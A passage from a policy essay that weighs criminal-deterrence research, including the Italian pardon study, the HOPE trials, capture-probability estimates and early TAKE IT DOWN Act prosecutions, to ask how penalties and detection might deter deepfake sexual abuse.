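The strongest evidence that harsher sentences deter crime comes from Italy. In July 2006, parliament cut three years from most prison sentences because the prisons were badly overcrowded, and almost 22,000 people left prison on 1 August. Under this pardon, anyone who committed another crime within five years and was sentenced to more than two years for it would also have to serve the cancelled part of their old sentence.

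Two men with the same original sentence could therefore face different penalties for reoffending. If one had entered prison a year before the other, he had one year less left to serve when the pardon came, and so faced one year less of extra prison time if he reoffended. The date a man entered prison is close to random. *The Deterrent Effects of Prison* (Drago, Galbiati and Vertova, 2009) used this to study 20,950 former prisoners with between 1 and 35 months left on their sentences.

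Within seven months, 11.5% of the released prisoners were back in prison. Each extra month of threatened punishment lowered the probability of return by 0.16 percentage points. Among people with a longer remaining term than was typical for their original sentence, 10.2% returned, compared with 12.9% of those with a shorter remaining term. Both groups had been released, so incapacitation doesn't explain the difference.

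Drago and colleagues convert this into an elasticity of −0.74 over seven months, and between −0.43 and −0.47 over a year. The conversion is less certain than the underlying result because it depends on what sentence former prisoners expect for a new crime. They assume about 53 months, which is the average original sentence plus the average cancelled term. If former prisoners expected only 12 months plus the cancelled term, the seven-month elasticity would be −0.37.

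A man who faced an extra month in prison for reoffending had also served one month less. Drago and colleagues assume that time in prison has no effect on later crime. Nagin reads the research as showing that prison either has no effect on reoffending or makes it slightly more likely. If prison makes reoffending more likely, the shorter stays account for some of the 0.16 points. But a study of prisoners in Georgia by the economist Ilyana Kuziemko found that longer stays reduced reoffending. If that was also true of these men, the threat had a larger effect than the 0.16 points suggest.

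People under 25 and older people responded similarly. People whose original sentences had been longer than about six years barely responded. The pardon excluded felony sex crimes, so the sample includes nobody convicted of them. Drago and colleagues also warn that the result may not hold for people who have never been to prison.

The Italian threat was much more like a suspended sentence than a higher statutory maximum. Each former prisoner could know how many months a judge would add to his sentence for a new crime. A boy who has never been to court has no such figure in mind. Similarly, each man in the Danish study had personally given his DNA. The largest effects of both severity and certainty therefore come from people who had already been caught and had a personal reason to know what they risked by offending again. For deepfake sexual abuse, this evidence better supports telling first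 offenders exactly what will happen if they reoffend than raising the maximum sentence for everyone.

### Swift, certain and small

If certainty and speed matter more than length, a short punishment that always follows quickly should work well. In an experiment that supports this, Weisburd and two colleagues randomly assigned people with unpaid court-ordered fines to different collection methods. The imminent threat of jail, even for a short time, was a powerful incentive to pay, an effect they called "the miracle of the cells".

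In 2004, Hawaii began trying the idea on a larger scale with Honest Opportunity Probation with Enforcement (HOPE), a programme for people on probation, who live in the community under a court's supervision. A judge warned each of them at the start that every violation would have a consequence. Anyone who failed a random drug test or broke another rule soon had a hearing and went to jail, usually for a short time. Eric Martin of the US National Institute of Justice writes that promising early findings prompted several evaluations.

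The US Justice Department then paid for a strict replication in four counties in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas. *Evaluation of the Honest Opportunity Probation with Enforcement Demonstration Field Experiment* (Lattimore, Dawes and colleagues, 2018) reports on 1,504 people randomly assigned to HOPE or ordinary probation. On average, they were 31 years old and had seven previous arrests.

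The earlier success did not reappear. The National Institute of Justice's *Rigorous Multi-Site Evaluation Finds HOPE Probation Model Offers No Advantage* (2018) reports that HOPE was generally no better than ordinary probation at preventing new arrests, new convictions or the loss of probation. CrimeSolutions, the Justice Department's register of evaluated programmes, reports that people in HOPE had significantly more new convictions, an average of 0.50 each, against 0.3 for people on ordinary probation. HOPE also cost more over the first six months.

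Poor delivery is an unlikely explanation, because the evaluators rated delivery very good to excellent. Unusually effective ordinary probation is not an obvious explanation either, because the four counties ran it in different ways and Lattimore and colleagues found much the same result in all of them. The researchers did not rule out that HOPE could work in other circumstances.

The threat of jail may have worked for fines but not in HOPE because paying a fine is a single act, while someone with a drug problem has to resist temptation every day. If so, the result is less relevant to a teenager who can simply decide not to open a nudify app. Still, HOPE was a large randomised trial of punishing every violation quickly and lightly, and that approach failed. This is a reason to doubt that a school could stop deepfakes with the same approach alone.

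### Certainty of what?

Of the stages between an offence and its punishment, almost all the evidence in favour of certainty concerns the first, capture.

This is why Nagin narrowed Beccaria's principle. He concludes that the "certainty of apprehension, and not the severity of the ensuing legal consequence" deters more. He says the research does not address whether making prison automatic for those who are caught, as mandatory minimum sentences do, deters people. Research on certainty therefore provides no support for Louisiana's five-year minimum for sexual deepfakes of minors, even though the law makes prison more certain after conviction.

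The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary for policymakers that draws on Nagin's work, goes further and says there is no evidence that deterrence increases when conviction or imprisonment becomes more likely. Researchers have mostly not tested these probabilities, so the lack of evidence doesn't show that they don't matter. To deter people, capture must also lead to something unpleasant. People in the fines experiment paid because they expected to go to jail if they didn't, and arrests that never had any consequence would presumably soon stop worrying anyone.

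### How strong is the comparison?

Chalfin and McCrary (2017) review the economic research in *Criminal Deterrence* and find considerable evidence that crime responds to police and "far less evidence that crime responds to the severity of criminal sanctions". The contrast looks less clear in the individual estimates.

| What changed | People studied | Elasticity of crime |
|---|---|---|
| Number of police (Chalfin and McCrary) | Residents of US cities | about −0.5 |
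| Patrols at hot spots (Sherman and Weisburd, in Nagin) | Anyone at high-crime addresses in Minneapolis | −0.1 to −0.2 |
| Chance of detection (Anker and colleagues) | Danish men aged 18–30 with a criminal charge | −2.7 |
| Sentence for a third strike (Helland and Tabarrok) | Californians with serious criminal records | about −0.14, if the term rose from 5 to 25 years |
| Expected sentence (Drago and colleagues) | Former prisoners in Italy | −0.74 over seven months, about −0.45 over a year |

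The figures for Minneapolis and California are converted from the percentage changes. On these numbers, a given percentage increase in expected sentence length in Italy deterred about as much crime as the same percentage increase in police in American cities, so those two rows alone show no advantage for certainty.

But 1% more police doesn't make capture 1% more likely, because officers spend much of their time on other things and many crimes happen where no officer could see them. Only the Danish estimate in the table measures the effect of the chance of detection itself. It is roughly four to six times the Italian estimate for severity, and both come from people with criminal records. This comparison is the best numerical support for putting certainty ahead of severity, though the two studies cover different countries, crimes and follow-up periods.

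A single study that varied both certainty and severity would be much better, but such studies are rare. Boston's Operation Ceasefire changed both. Police told youth gangs that if any member committed a serious act of violence, the whole group would face every available legal penalty, including prosecution for unrelated drug offences. Similar programmes followed in other cities. Early estimates of the effects were very large, and later ones were more modest. Because so much changed at once, nobody can say how much of any effect came from certainty and how much from severity.

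The case for severity is stronger for short sentences than for long ones. The fines experiment and the three-strikes studies fit the flattening curve Nagin prefers, and the *Five Things* summary says short sentences may deter. This supports a modest penalty for deepfakes more than it supports raising the penalty from two years to seven.

### From street crime to an image on a phone

Most of this research is about adults who steal, assault people or carry guns. Some of its findings are harder than others to apply to deepfake sexual abuse.

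The evidence on police numbers applies least well to deepfake abuse. If Nagin is right that police deter mainly by standing guard, most of that effect disappears when a boy makes an image alone in his bedroom. Less visible crimes also respond less to police numbers. Anker and colleagues cite elasticities from Chalfin and McCrary of −0.67 for murder and −0.56 for robbery, but only −0.23 for burglary. Fraud is probably closer to online abuse than any street crime is, and it also rose less than robbery when Denmark lost its police.

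Forums and chat groups where many offenders gather are something like hot spots for online abuse. A moderator or an undercover officer could watch them, and a warning on a search page might have some of the effect of a passing patrol. But the finding that crime doesn't move elsewhere may not apply online, because the user of a closed chat group may need only a new link, while a robber who avoids one corner has to find another that suits him.

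The research on DNA is more useful because it concerns identifying offenders after the crime. Account details, payment records and network addresses can connect a person to an image much as DNA connects him to a crime scene. However, Anker and colleagues point out that people shed skin cells constantly, so few criminals can avoid leaving DNA. It is much easier to hide online, using a false name and a service that masks one's network address. Better tracing also helps mainly against anonymous adults, since victims targeted by a schoolmate often suspect him already.

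Neither study can show how a 14-year-old would respond to a greater chance of capture or a longer sentence. The Danish men were at least 18, although the first-year effect came mainly from those under 24, and the average age in the Italian sample was almost 39.

The Danish elasticity comes from crimes that police already solved about 40% of the time. A 12% improvement on that rate adds nearly five percentage points to the chance of capture. If the chance starts at 1%, the same improvement adds about a tenth of a percentage point. For the boy in the earlier example, the expected penalty would rise only from 0.8 to 0.9 points, still far below his benefit of 4. How much better detection would deter deepfakes therefore depends heavily on how often police catch offenders now.

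## How likely a deepfake offender is to be caught

Nobody knows what share of deepfake offenders the police catch, because the total number of offences is unknown. The best substitute is to estimate that share from the separate steps between the offence and a consequence for the offender, using data for each step where they exist.

### Four steps, multiplied

An offender faces a consequence only if four things happen. The victim learns that the image exists. She or someone else reports it to a person who can act, such as a teacher or police officer. Investigators work out who made or posted it. Then a school, prosecutor or court takes action against the offender.

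If the chances of these steps are a, r, i and f, the probability of a consequence is a × r × i × f. The chance of being caught, p in the deterrence model, is a × r × i. These formulas hold even if the steps are not independent, as long as each rate covers only the cases that passed the previous step. If each step succeeds half the time, only about 6% of offences lead to a consequence.

A police clearance rate is the share of offences known to police for which they identify or arrest a suspect. It leaves out offences the police never learn of, so it can be much higher than an offender's chance of being caught. Suppose 1,000 people each post one sexual deepfake. Of the victims, 500 find out and 100 go to the police, who identify the offender in 60 cases. Prosecutors charge 20 people. The clearance rate is 60%, but each offender's chance of being caught is 6% and the chance of being charged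 is 2%.

The clearance rate can even fall while the risk to offenders rises. Suppose 100 victims report and police identify 60 offenders. A publicity campaign then persuades 300 victims to report, but many of the additional victims do not know who did it, and police identify 90 offenders. The clearance rate has halved from 60% to 30%, although police have caught 50% more offenders. The same caution applies to the clearance rates that South Korean police publish.

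### Who finds out, and who reports it

A woman may never find out that a deepfake of her is in a forum album, though a girl has a fair chance of hearing about one that goes round her school. Victims who do find out often tell no one. In Thorn's survey of deepfake nudes among young people, 62% said they would tell a parent if it happened to them, but only 34% of actual victims had done so. The survey included few victims, so the second figure could be some way off, but the gap suggests that people overestimate how readily they would report. Parents who are told may call the school instead of the police, so probably less than a third of cases reach the police.

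Much abuse can go unreported even when it is blatant. James Strahler of Columbus, Ohio, the first person convicted under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, harassed at least six women with real and AI-made nude images. One of them waited almost two weeks for the messages to stop before she went to the police, according to the Court Watch reporter Peter Beck. When officers examined Strahler's phone, they learned that he had targeted two other women.

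Online platforms can sometimes take the victim's place in this chain by reporting the material themselves. US law requires them to report CSAM they become aware of to the CyberTipline, run by the non-profit National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes reports to the police. In October 2026, sheriff's deputies in Parker County, Texas, accused a teenager of possessing AI-made CSAM and uploading it to TikTok. TikTok had shared information about the material with NCMEC, according to CBS News' *North Texas teen accused of possessing, uploading AI-generated child sexual abuse material* (2026). A case like this can start without any victim knowing that an image exists, if the platform's software or staff recognise the material.

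Women over 18 have no such backup. The TAKE IT DOWN Act requires platforms to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request, but not to tell the police who posted it. The victim therefore has to find or hear about the image herself, then report it separately to the police if she wants an investigation.

### What 1.5 million AI reports contain

NCMEC received 4,700 CyberTipline reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Most of these reports do not identify an offender, so the totals do not show how many offenders platforms are catching.

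Amazon's AI division sent 1.1 million of the 2025 reports, and according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* they contained no actionable information. Amazon had been scanning the data it uses to train its models. All of the company's 380,000 reports from the first half of the year concerned known abuse images of real victims, according to the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School. Amazon says none of the material was AI-generated. The company also says it warned NCMEC in 2024 that it would not have enough information to make its reports actionable, according to a statement quoted in Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*.

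The other 400,000 or so are a mixture:

| AI-related CyberTipline reports, 2025 | Number | Does the report concern a user? |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, training data | 1.1 million | No |
| Other companies, training data | over 12,000 | No |
| Users who tried to generate CSAM by uploading a file | over 30,000 | Yes |
| Users who generated or possessed AI-made CSAM | over 7,000 | Yes |
| All other AI-related reports | about 350,000 | Varies |

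The last row is the total minus the other rows. NCMEC counts any file, chat or activity in which generative AI was connected with the exploitation, so many of those reports may not involve making an image.

About 37,000 reports, or 2.5% of the total, clearly concern someone who made, tried to make or possessed AI-made CSAM. They don't amount to 37,000 identifiable suspects, because one person can generate many reports and an account may carry a false name. UNICEF estimates that there were 1.1 million child victims in a year in just nine countries, whereas platforms report users worldwide. The figures aren't comparable enough to give a detection rate, partly because some fake nudes of children don't meet the legal definition of CSAM. But they make it very unlikely that platforms report most of these offences.

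Most of the growth from 67,000 to 1.5 million came from a single company's scans of its own training data, so it is also no evidence that offending grew 22-fold.

### From a report to a charge

The best figures on what happens after a victim goes to the police come from England and Wales. In 2023 the domestic abuse charity Refuge published data it had obtained from 24 police forces. These forces recorded 13,860 intimate-image offences between January 2019 and July 2022, and 4% of the offences led to a charge or summons.

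This 4% is i × f, the chance that police identify a suspect multiplied by the chance that a charge follows. It is much lower than a clearance rate would be, because police often identify a suspect but bring no charge. Many of these cases involve a former partner whom the victim can name, so most cases that end without a charge probably fail after the suspect is identified, when the evidence falls short or the victim no longer wants to continue.

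The figure may not fit deepfakes well. Nearly all the cases involved genuine images, because the main offence at the time did not cover a fake nude made from an innocent photograph. Prosecutors also had to prove that the offender meant to cause distress, which the basic sharing offence has not required since January 2024. Both changes should make charges easier to bring. But someone can post a deepfake of a person they have never met, so police will more often have no suspect.

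Investigators without a suspect depend on records, which can be detailed. Court Watch's *FBI Got Grok to Hand Over Prompts Used to Create Nonconsensual Porn* describes a warrant served on the company X for the instructions a man had allegedly typed into its chatbot, Grok, to create more than 200 sexual videos of a woman he knew. The FBI already had his name, but a detective who has only an image must first work out which of the many services produced it. Kolina Koltai, who investigates nudify services for Bellingcat, told Michigan Public (*Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI*, 2026) that operators buy several web domains each and that others are ready to replace any site that closes. Some image generators also run entirely on the user's own computer, so no company has a record of what he made.

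### The first federal cases

In April 2026, María Elvira Salazar, who sponsored the TAKE IT DOWN Act in the House of Representatives, promised that people who use the technology against women or children "will be found, prosecuted, and locked up" (Office of Rep. María Elvira Salazar, *Rep. Salazar Marks First DOJ Conviction Under Landmark TAKE IT DOWN Act*, 2026). By mid-July, 14 months after the Act came into force, federal prosecutors had charged three people under it, according to Beck's count.

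| Defendant | Alleged or admitted volume | How investigators reached him | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| James Strahler, 38, Ohio | At least 6 women, and boys from his community; over 700 images posted | A victim went to the police | Guilty plea in April 2026; 15 years in September |
| Cornelius Shannon, 51, New Jersey | About 90 women; at least 360 albums | Profile picture matched to driver records | Charged in May 2026 |
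| Arturo Hernandez, 20, Texas | About 50 women; about 113 albums | Reused account names, an email address and a network address | Charged in May 2026 |

Strahler's case began when the woman who had waited almost two weeks contacted the police in Hilliard, Ohio, who questioned him two days later. He had been posing as a sympathetic friend but admitted sending the messages. On 5 January 2025, local authorities charged him with misdemeanours. A detective explained in A&E Crime + Investigation's *An Ohio Man Was the First to Be Convicted* that Ohio had no law that fitted better. Strahler was soon free under an order to stay away from the victim, and by April he was sending images to one of her co-workers.

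More women came forward in June, and the local police passed the case to the FBI. The US Department of Justice's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material* lists more than 24 AI platforms and 100 web-based models on the man's phone, as well as 2,400 images and videos that investigators flagged beyond those he had posted. Cole (2026) reports in *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* that a judge sentenced him to 15 years on 8 September 2026. Since the Take It Down Act allows at most three years for an offence, most of that term must reflect his other crimes of cyberstalking and producing obscene images of children.

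The police caught Strahler within days of the first report, but he carried on. Quick and certain capture did not deter him, at least while the consequence was a misdemeanour charge and an order to keep away. He is one very unusual man, so his case is weak evidence about offenders in general, but it fits the earlier point that capture has to lead to something unpleasant in order to deter.

The FBI traced anonymous accounts to Shannon and Hernandez. According to the US Department of Justice's *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography*, viewers had opened Shannon's albums millions of times and Hernandez's nearly a million times. Shannon had 240 albums, according to Offenhartz (2026) in *They created AI nudes that got millions of views online*. Both men are presumed innocent, and each faces up to two years in prison if convicted.

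Neither man had hidden his identity well. Beck reports that Shannon's profile on the adult site had a picture that agents could match to his driver's licence records. Hernandez used anonymous email addresses, but he chose similar names for different accounts, and an Instagram account in his own name listed an email address connected with the uploads. According to the legal website FindLaw, the FBI also matched the network address behind the posts to the town where he had gone to high school. These two cases don't show how often the FBI could find someone who left no such obvious traces.

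The count of three defendants covers one statute up to July, so it omits any later defendants and deepfake cases that prosecutors brought under other laws. In June 2026, federal prosecutors charged a 21-year-old New Yorker with cyberstalking for allegedly posting AI-made nudes of a college student in Georgia. The US Department of Justice's *New York Man Faces Federal Cyberstalking Charge After Posting AI-Generated Nude Images* dates his conduct to between January and March 2025, before the Act applied. State courts handle other cases, such as one in Pennsylvania in which two boys received probation in March 2026 for making explicit images of classmates.

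Even so, the federal total is tiny. If 2% of the roughly 21 million Americans aged 13 to 17 have made a sexual deepfake, as Thorn's survey suggests, that is about 400,000 people, and none of the three defendants is in that age group. Most such cases would belong in state courts anyway. Adam Scott Wandt of John Jay College of Criminal Justice told A&E that the behaviour is too common for federal prosecutors to take every case, so state laws are needed most.

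The process is also slow. Strahler was sentenced 20 months after the first complaint against him, and the indictment in the Georgia case came more than a year after the alleged harassment ended.

### Two worked estimates

The chain gives very different results for a pupil who shares an image at school and an adult who posts one under a pseudonym. Each cell in the table gives a middle value followed by a range. For the pupil, a report means someone tells a parent or teacher, and the consequence is punishment at school or at home. For the adult, a report means someone tells the police, and the consequence is a criminal charge.

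| Step | Pupil who shares at school | Anonymous poster |
|---|---|---|
| Victim learns of the image (a) | 70% (50–90%) | 30% (10–60%) |
| Someone reports it (r) | 40% (30–60%) | 20% (10–40%) |
| Investigators identify him (i) | 80% (60–90%) | 20% (5–50%) |
| **Chance of being caught (a × r × i)** | **22% (9–49%)** | **1.2% (0.05–12%)** |
| A consequence follows (f) | 70% (50–90%) | 25% (10–50%) |
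| **Chance of a consequence** | **16% (4.5–44%)** | **0.3% (0.005–6%)** |

Most of these inputs are assumptions, and only three draw on any data. The 40% for reporting at school is based on Thorn's finding that 34% of victims told a parent, raised slightly because a teacher may hear of the image another way. For the anonymous poster, the middle values for identification and charge multiply to 5%, close to the 4% from England and Wales. The 5% may be too high, because the suspects in those cases were usually easier to find than an anonymous poster. The chance of identifying a pupil is set at 80% because classmates often know where an image came from.

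The ends of each range assume that every step goes as badly or as well as it plausibly could, so the true value is probably well inside them. For the anonymous poster, the range is so wide that the middle value gives little more than the order of magnitude.

The difference between the two offenders is more reliable than either number. At the middle values, the pupil is nearly 20 times as likely to be caught as the anonymous poster, and a gap would remain even if there were large errors in the inputs. If the poster's chance were five times the middle value, it would still be only 6%.

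Even the low estimate of a pupil's chance of being caught, 9%, is above the 5% at which the boy in the earlier example would have decided not to make the image. That threshold came from invented numbers, but it shows that the real chance of being caught in a school could be high enough to deter pupils, if they knew about it and cared about the consequences. Where pupils are not deterred, the reason may be their perception of the risk more than the risk itself.

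A pupil is far less likely to face formal legal action than to be caught. We assume that adults who identify him tell the police in a quarter of cases (range 10% to 50%), and that the police or prosecutors take formal action in a quarter of those (also 10% to 50%). Multiplying these rates by his chance of being caught gives 1.4%, with a range from about 0.1% to 12%. On these figures, a boy who shares a fake nude is roughly 11 times as likely to face punishment from his school or parents as from the law. Changing the statutory maximum sentence affects only the legal risk.

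The chance of capture is the product of the probabilities at each step, so doubling any one of them doubles it, but none can exceed 100%. In this example, investigators already identify 80% of reported pupils, so identifying all of them would raise the chance of capture only from 22% to 28%. If twice as many victims told an adult, it would rise to 45%. For the anonymous poster, the probability at every step could rise a lot, and better tracing alone could multiply his risk of capture several times.

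### Why prolific offenders get caught

These chances apply to one image of one victim. Someone who targets many people runs the risk again each time. If each victim brings a separate 1.2% chance of capture, an anonymous poster with n victims has a total chance of 1 − 0.988ⁿ:

| Number of victims | Chance of being caught at least once |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% |
| 6 | 7% |
| 50 | 45% |
| 90 | 66% |

The last two rows match the numbers of women whom Hernandez and Shannon allegedly depicted. The calculation crudely assumes that the chances are equal and independent. A man who hides his identity well hides it from the investigators of every victim, so his total risk rises more slowly than calculated. But the risk also increases because investigators with limited time choose the accounts with the most victims, and because millions of views give many people the opportunity to recognise someone.

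Volume set the three federal defendants apart. Shannon and Hernandez had allegedly published hundreds of albums between them in a year, while Strahler had fewer adult victims but continued after police had intervened several times. Beck concludes that the Act has been useful against the most prolific and persistent offenders, but that it is unclear how well it can prevent more isolated cases.

Prosecuting such people is sensible because a single arrest can end the abuse of dozens of women, but it is a weaker threat to everyone else. A man who wants to make one video of a former girlfriend faces something like a 1% chance of being caught, compared with Shannon's accumulated 66%. His risk is higher if the woman guesses that it was him. If he follows the news, he may also notice that the men in it had done far more than he intends to.

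### Images that nobody shares

These estimates are all for shared images. If the maker shows the image to nobody, the victim has almost no way of learning about it, so the maker is very unlikely to be caught. In Thorn's survey, 27% of young makers kept their images private. If their chance of being caught is close to zero, the average for all pupils who make an image falls from 22% to about 16%.

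Police find private images mostly while looking for something else or after a tip from a company. They found most of Strahler's collection because his victims had complained about his messages. In September 2026, a man in Utah was sentenced to five years in prison after officers found digitally altered CSAM on his phone, according to the US Department of Justice's *Washington County Man Sentenced to Five Years’ Imprisonment* (2026). AI companies can detect an offence before the image exists, as shown by the 30,000 reports of users who uploaded a file to try to generate CSAM. But this works only when a service checks uploads and reports offenders, and a nudify app whose business is making these images has little reason to do either.

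Someone who makes a deepfake image and keeps it to himself is therefore very unlikely to be caught, even where making one is a crime, as it now is in England and Wales. Such laws let police bring a charge if they find the image while searching a phone, and act before it spreads if a friend or parent sees it, but a boy using an app alone has little reason to expect either to happen.

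## What offenders believe about the risk, and whether warnings change it

A penalty can deter someone only if he believes he might receive it. On the earlier estimate, a pupil who shares a fake nude at school has about a 22% chance of being caught, but if he thinks the chance is 1%, he will act on that belief. Perceived risk is the potential offender's own estimate of his chance of being caught, and the study of how it affects behaviour is called perceptual deterrence.

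### How well beliefs match reality

People's beliefs about punishment have little to do with how much punishment there is. In *The Missing Link in General Deterrence Research*, Kleck and colleagues (2005) asked 1,500 residents of 54 large urban counties in the United States how certain, severe and swift they believed punishment was, and generally found no detectable link between their answers and actual punishment where they lived. Apel's (2013) review, *Sanctions, Perceptions, and Crime*, concluded that most people know roughly which penalties the law allows but are bad at estimating how likely punishment is. Groups with more experience of common offences, such as marijuana use, estimate better.

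Better detection therefore deters crime only if offenders come to believe they are more likely to be caught, and that belief changes their behaviour. The elasticity of crime with respect to the real chance of capture is the product of the elasticities at these two steps. If a 10% rise in the real chance raises the believed chance by only 1%, it deters no more than a 1% rise that offenders noticed in full.

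This is consistent with the evidence that policing deters crime. A man who sees a patrol car has a reason to think about being caught, even if he doesn't know the county's arrest rate. So did the Danish men, who had given the police their DNA in person. Most of the people Kleck and colleagues interviewed had no such reason to think about the risk. A boy who is about to use a nudify app doesn't have one either, unless someone tells him about the risk or he has been caught before.

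The second step also looks fairly weak. Tyler (2024), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, concludes that perceived certainty matters most, followed by speed and then severity, but that all three effects are usually small. In a study of drug laws that he cites, differences in perceived risk explained about 5% of the variation in drug use. He also cites an estimate that a risk below about 30% has little or no effect. If so, a pupil's 22% would be too low to matter, but there is little evidence for any exact threshold.

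Publicity can raise perceived risk while the real risk stays the same, but the effect may not last. Tyler describes a publicised crackdown on drunk driving that reduced the offence until drivers realised that the police still rarely caught anyone. He argues that law enforcement relies heavily on people overestimating the risk. If anonymous posters' real chance of capture is about 1%, a campaign that told them so could reassure them. Accurate information might deter pupils, whose real risk is higher.

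### What people said would have stopped them

The best-known figures on beliefs about image abuse come from the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, a US non-profit that campaigns against such abuse. Its leader, the law professor Mary Anne Franks, told Mithani that the organisation pushes for criminal penalties because of these figures.

*2017 Nationwide Online Study of Nonconsensual Porn Victimization and Perpetration* (Eaton, Jacobs and Ruvalcaba, 2017) surveyed 3,044 American adults recruited through Facebook adverts. Of these, 159 (5.2%) said they had knowingly shared a sexually explicit image or video of someone without consent. The researchers asked them "What might have stopped you from sharing the image(s)?" and let them choose as many answers as they liked.

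| What might have stopped them | Number (of 159) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Having to register as a sex offender | 96 | 60% |
| Possible imprisonment | 88 | 55% |
| A federal felony (a serious crime) | 82 | 52% |
| A felony in their state | 81 | 51% |
| A possible lawsuit | 74 | 47% |
| A minor federal offence | 73 | 46% |
| A possible fine | 72 | 45% |
| A minor offence in their state | 71 | 45% |
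| Taking more time to think | 66 | 42% |
| Knowing how much it would hurt the person | 64 | 40% |
| Having to give their real name with the image | 50 | 31% |
| Nothing | 20 | 13% |
| The person doing what they wanted | 4 | 3% |

The two most popular answers were also the harshest, but only ten more people chose a state felony than chose a minor state offence, and as many chose a fine as chose the minor offence. If these answers are accurate, most of the deterrent effect comes from having some penalty at all, which supports creating an offence much more than it supports raising the maximum sentence.

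The wording also mixes severity with certainty, because the most popular answer described a definite consequence ("had to register"), while the one about prison described only a possible one. No answer mentioned the chance of being caught, or parents, friends or employers finding out. Every answer about the law began with "If I knew", so respondents had to imagine knowing a rule they may never have heard of at the time.

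People's accounts of what would have stopped them are unreliable, because it is easy to claim afterwards that prison would have been a deterrent, and doing so makes them look more law-abiding. Only 13% said that nothing would have stopped them. In the randomised trials described below, however, most of the men who would otherwise have gone ahead did so even after a legal warning. The comparison is loose, since reading a warning differs from knowing that a penalty will follow, but it suggests that the survey figures for deterrence are much too high.

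Eaton and colleagues caution that the sample does not represent American adults. It also includes nobody under 18, and the questions were not about deepfakes. Still, 126 of the 159 said they were just sharing the image with friends and didn't mean to hurt anyone. Many had sent it by text message or shown it in person. They sound more like a schoolmate who passes round a fake nude than an anonymous man in a forum. About two in five said they might have been stopped by more time to think or by knowing how much it would hurt, neither of which requires a penalty.

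### What forum users made of the new law

People who make deepfakes and post them anonymously may think quite differently. Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *It Takes a Forum*, analysed 282,154 comments on the message board 4chan and 78,308 posts and comments on Reddit, all from June to November 2025, shortly after the TAKE IT DOWN Act became law. They conclude that many members of these communities know about the laws but don't worry about them.

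In an October 2025 exchange on 4chan, one user asked whether anyone had been arrested under the new American law. Another replied that nobody had, and that people still posted deepfakes of celebrities every day. The second user judged the law by whether anyone seemed to be enforcing it, as deterrence theory predicts. The first federal conviction came six months later.

Even people who follow the law closely enough to look for gaps can get it wrong. In August 2025, a user argued that AI pornography of celebrities was still legal in the UK, so British users were safe for now. In England and Wales, the law against making a sexual deepfake of an adult was not yet in force, but sharing one was already a crime.

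I am cautious about concluding from this that the Act deters nobody. Medeiros and colleagues report a few exchanges in which users dismissed the law, but they don't count how many users did, so we can't tell how common the attitude is. Anyone the Act frightened away had also stopped posting, which makes forum users look harder to deter than deepfake makers in general. And some long-standing members evidently took American law seriously, because they cited it as a reason for changing where they shared images, though they didn't stop sharing them.

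Comparing the number of active users before and after the Act would be more informative, but the 4chan data begin in June 2025, when the criminal provisions were already in force.

### Can a law teach that something is wrong?

A law might prevent offences even among people who never expect to be caught, if it persuades them that the conduct is wrong. In *Criminalizing Revenge Porn* (2014), Franks and fellow law professor Danielle Citron argued for making it a crime to share intimate images without consent, partly because society had long played down harms that mainly affect women. McAdams, in *The Expressive Powers of Law* (2015), describes how a law can change behaviour without any threat, for example when a new law shows people that others disapprove of something more strongly than they had realised.

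In the deterrence model, guilt deters more than an equally severe punishment because a boy feels it every time he makes an image, whether or not anyone catches him. In the earlier example, the benefit to the boy was 4 points and his expected cost at a 1% chance of being caught was 0.8. Guilt worth a little over 3.2 points would stop him, whereas the legal penalty would have to exceed 340 points to do the same.

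It is unclear whether a statute can produce that guilt. Tyler argues that moral values and respect for legal authorities influence compliance more than fear of punishment does. This shows that values matter, but not that passing a law changes them. Legislatures often ban something because most people already think it is wrong. If a boy cares mainly about making his friends laugh, the disapproval of strangers may not bother him much.

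Threats can weaken moral motives. In the experiment reported in *A Fine Is a Price*, which Tyler cites, Israeli day-care centres began fining parents who collected their children late, and more parents came late. The usual explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping the staff waiting, but the fine made lateness seem like a service they could pay for. This is less of a worry for deepfake laws, because a prison sentence is harder to mistake for a price than a small fine is, but it may matter for light school punishments that nobody explains.

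People also can't learn from a law they haven't heard of. Mithani points out that most teenagers don't keep up with criminal codes, and that nobody has comprehensively researched how many American schools teach pupils about online exploitation.

Researchers could separate the law's effect on moral beliefs from fear of punishment by studying people who have almost no chance of being caught, such as those who make a sexual deepfake and show it to nobody. If fewer people did this after making one became a crime, a change in moral beliefs would be a more likely explanation than deterrence.

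Such a study would have to be much larger than Thorn's latest survey, which had 657 respondents. If 2% of teenagers make these images and a new law halves that to 1%, researchers would need to survey about 2,300 teenagers before the law and another 2,300 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. To rule out other causes, they could also survey teenagers in a similar country without a new law, but each survey would then need about 4,600 teenagers.

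A randomised trial in schools could test the same idea more directly. One group of schools would teach pupils that making a sexual deepfake is a crime and what the penalty is. A second group would teach that it is a crime and how it hurts people, without mentioning the penalty, and the rest would carry on as before. If pupils in the second group later reported making as few images as those in the first, the threat of the penalty would be adding little.

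### A warning just before the act

The best evidence on changing behaviour comes from trials in which researchers warned people just as they were about to do something wrong. In *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images*, Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues (2022) created a real fitness website for men in Australia and put a fake advert on it, offering free pornography to anyone who uploaded a sexual picture of a woman.

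Of the site's visitors, 528 clicked on the advert. A program randomly sent each of them either straight to the fake pornography site's entrance page or to a warning first. The warning read "It's a crime to share sexual images of people who look under 18" and gave the web address of Australia's online safety regulator. For some of the men, the warning also included a nine-second animation of a man being arrested after uploading a sexual image.

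Without a warning, 60% of the men tried to enter the site, compared with 43% of those shown the text warning and 38% of those shown the animated one. The text warning therefore stopped 28% of the men who would otherwise have tried to enter, and the animated warning stopped 37%. The difference between the two warnings could easily be due to chance.

An earlier trial by the same team used an advert for "barely legal" pornography. Among people who saw no warning, 73% tried to enter the site, compared with 50% of those who saw a message about police monitoring or criminal law.

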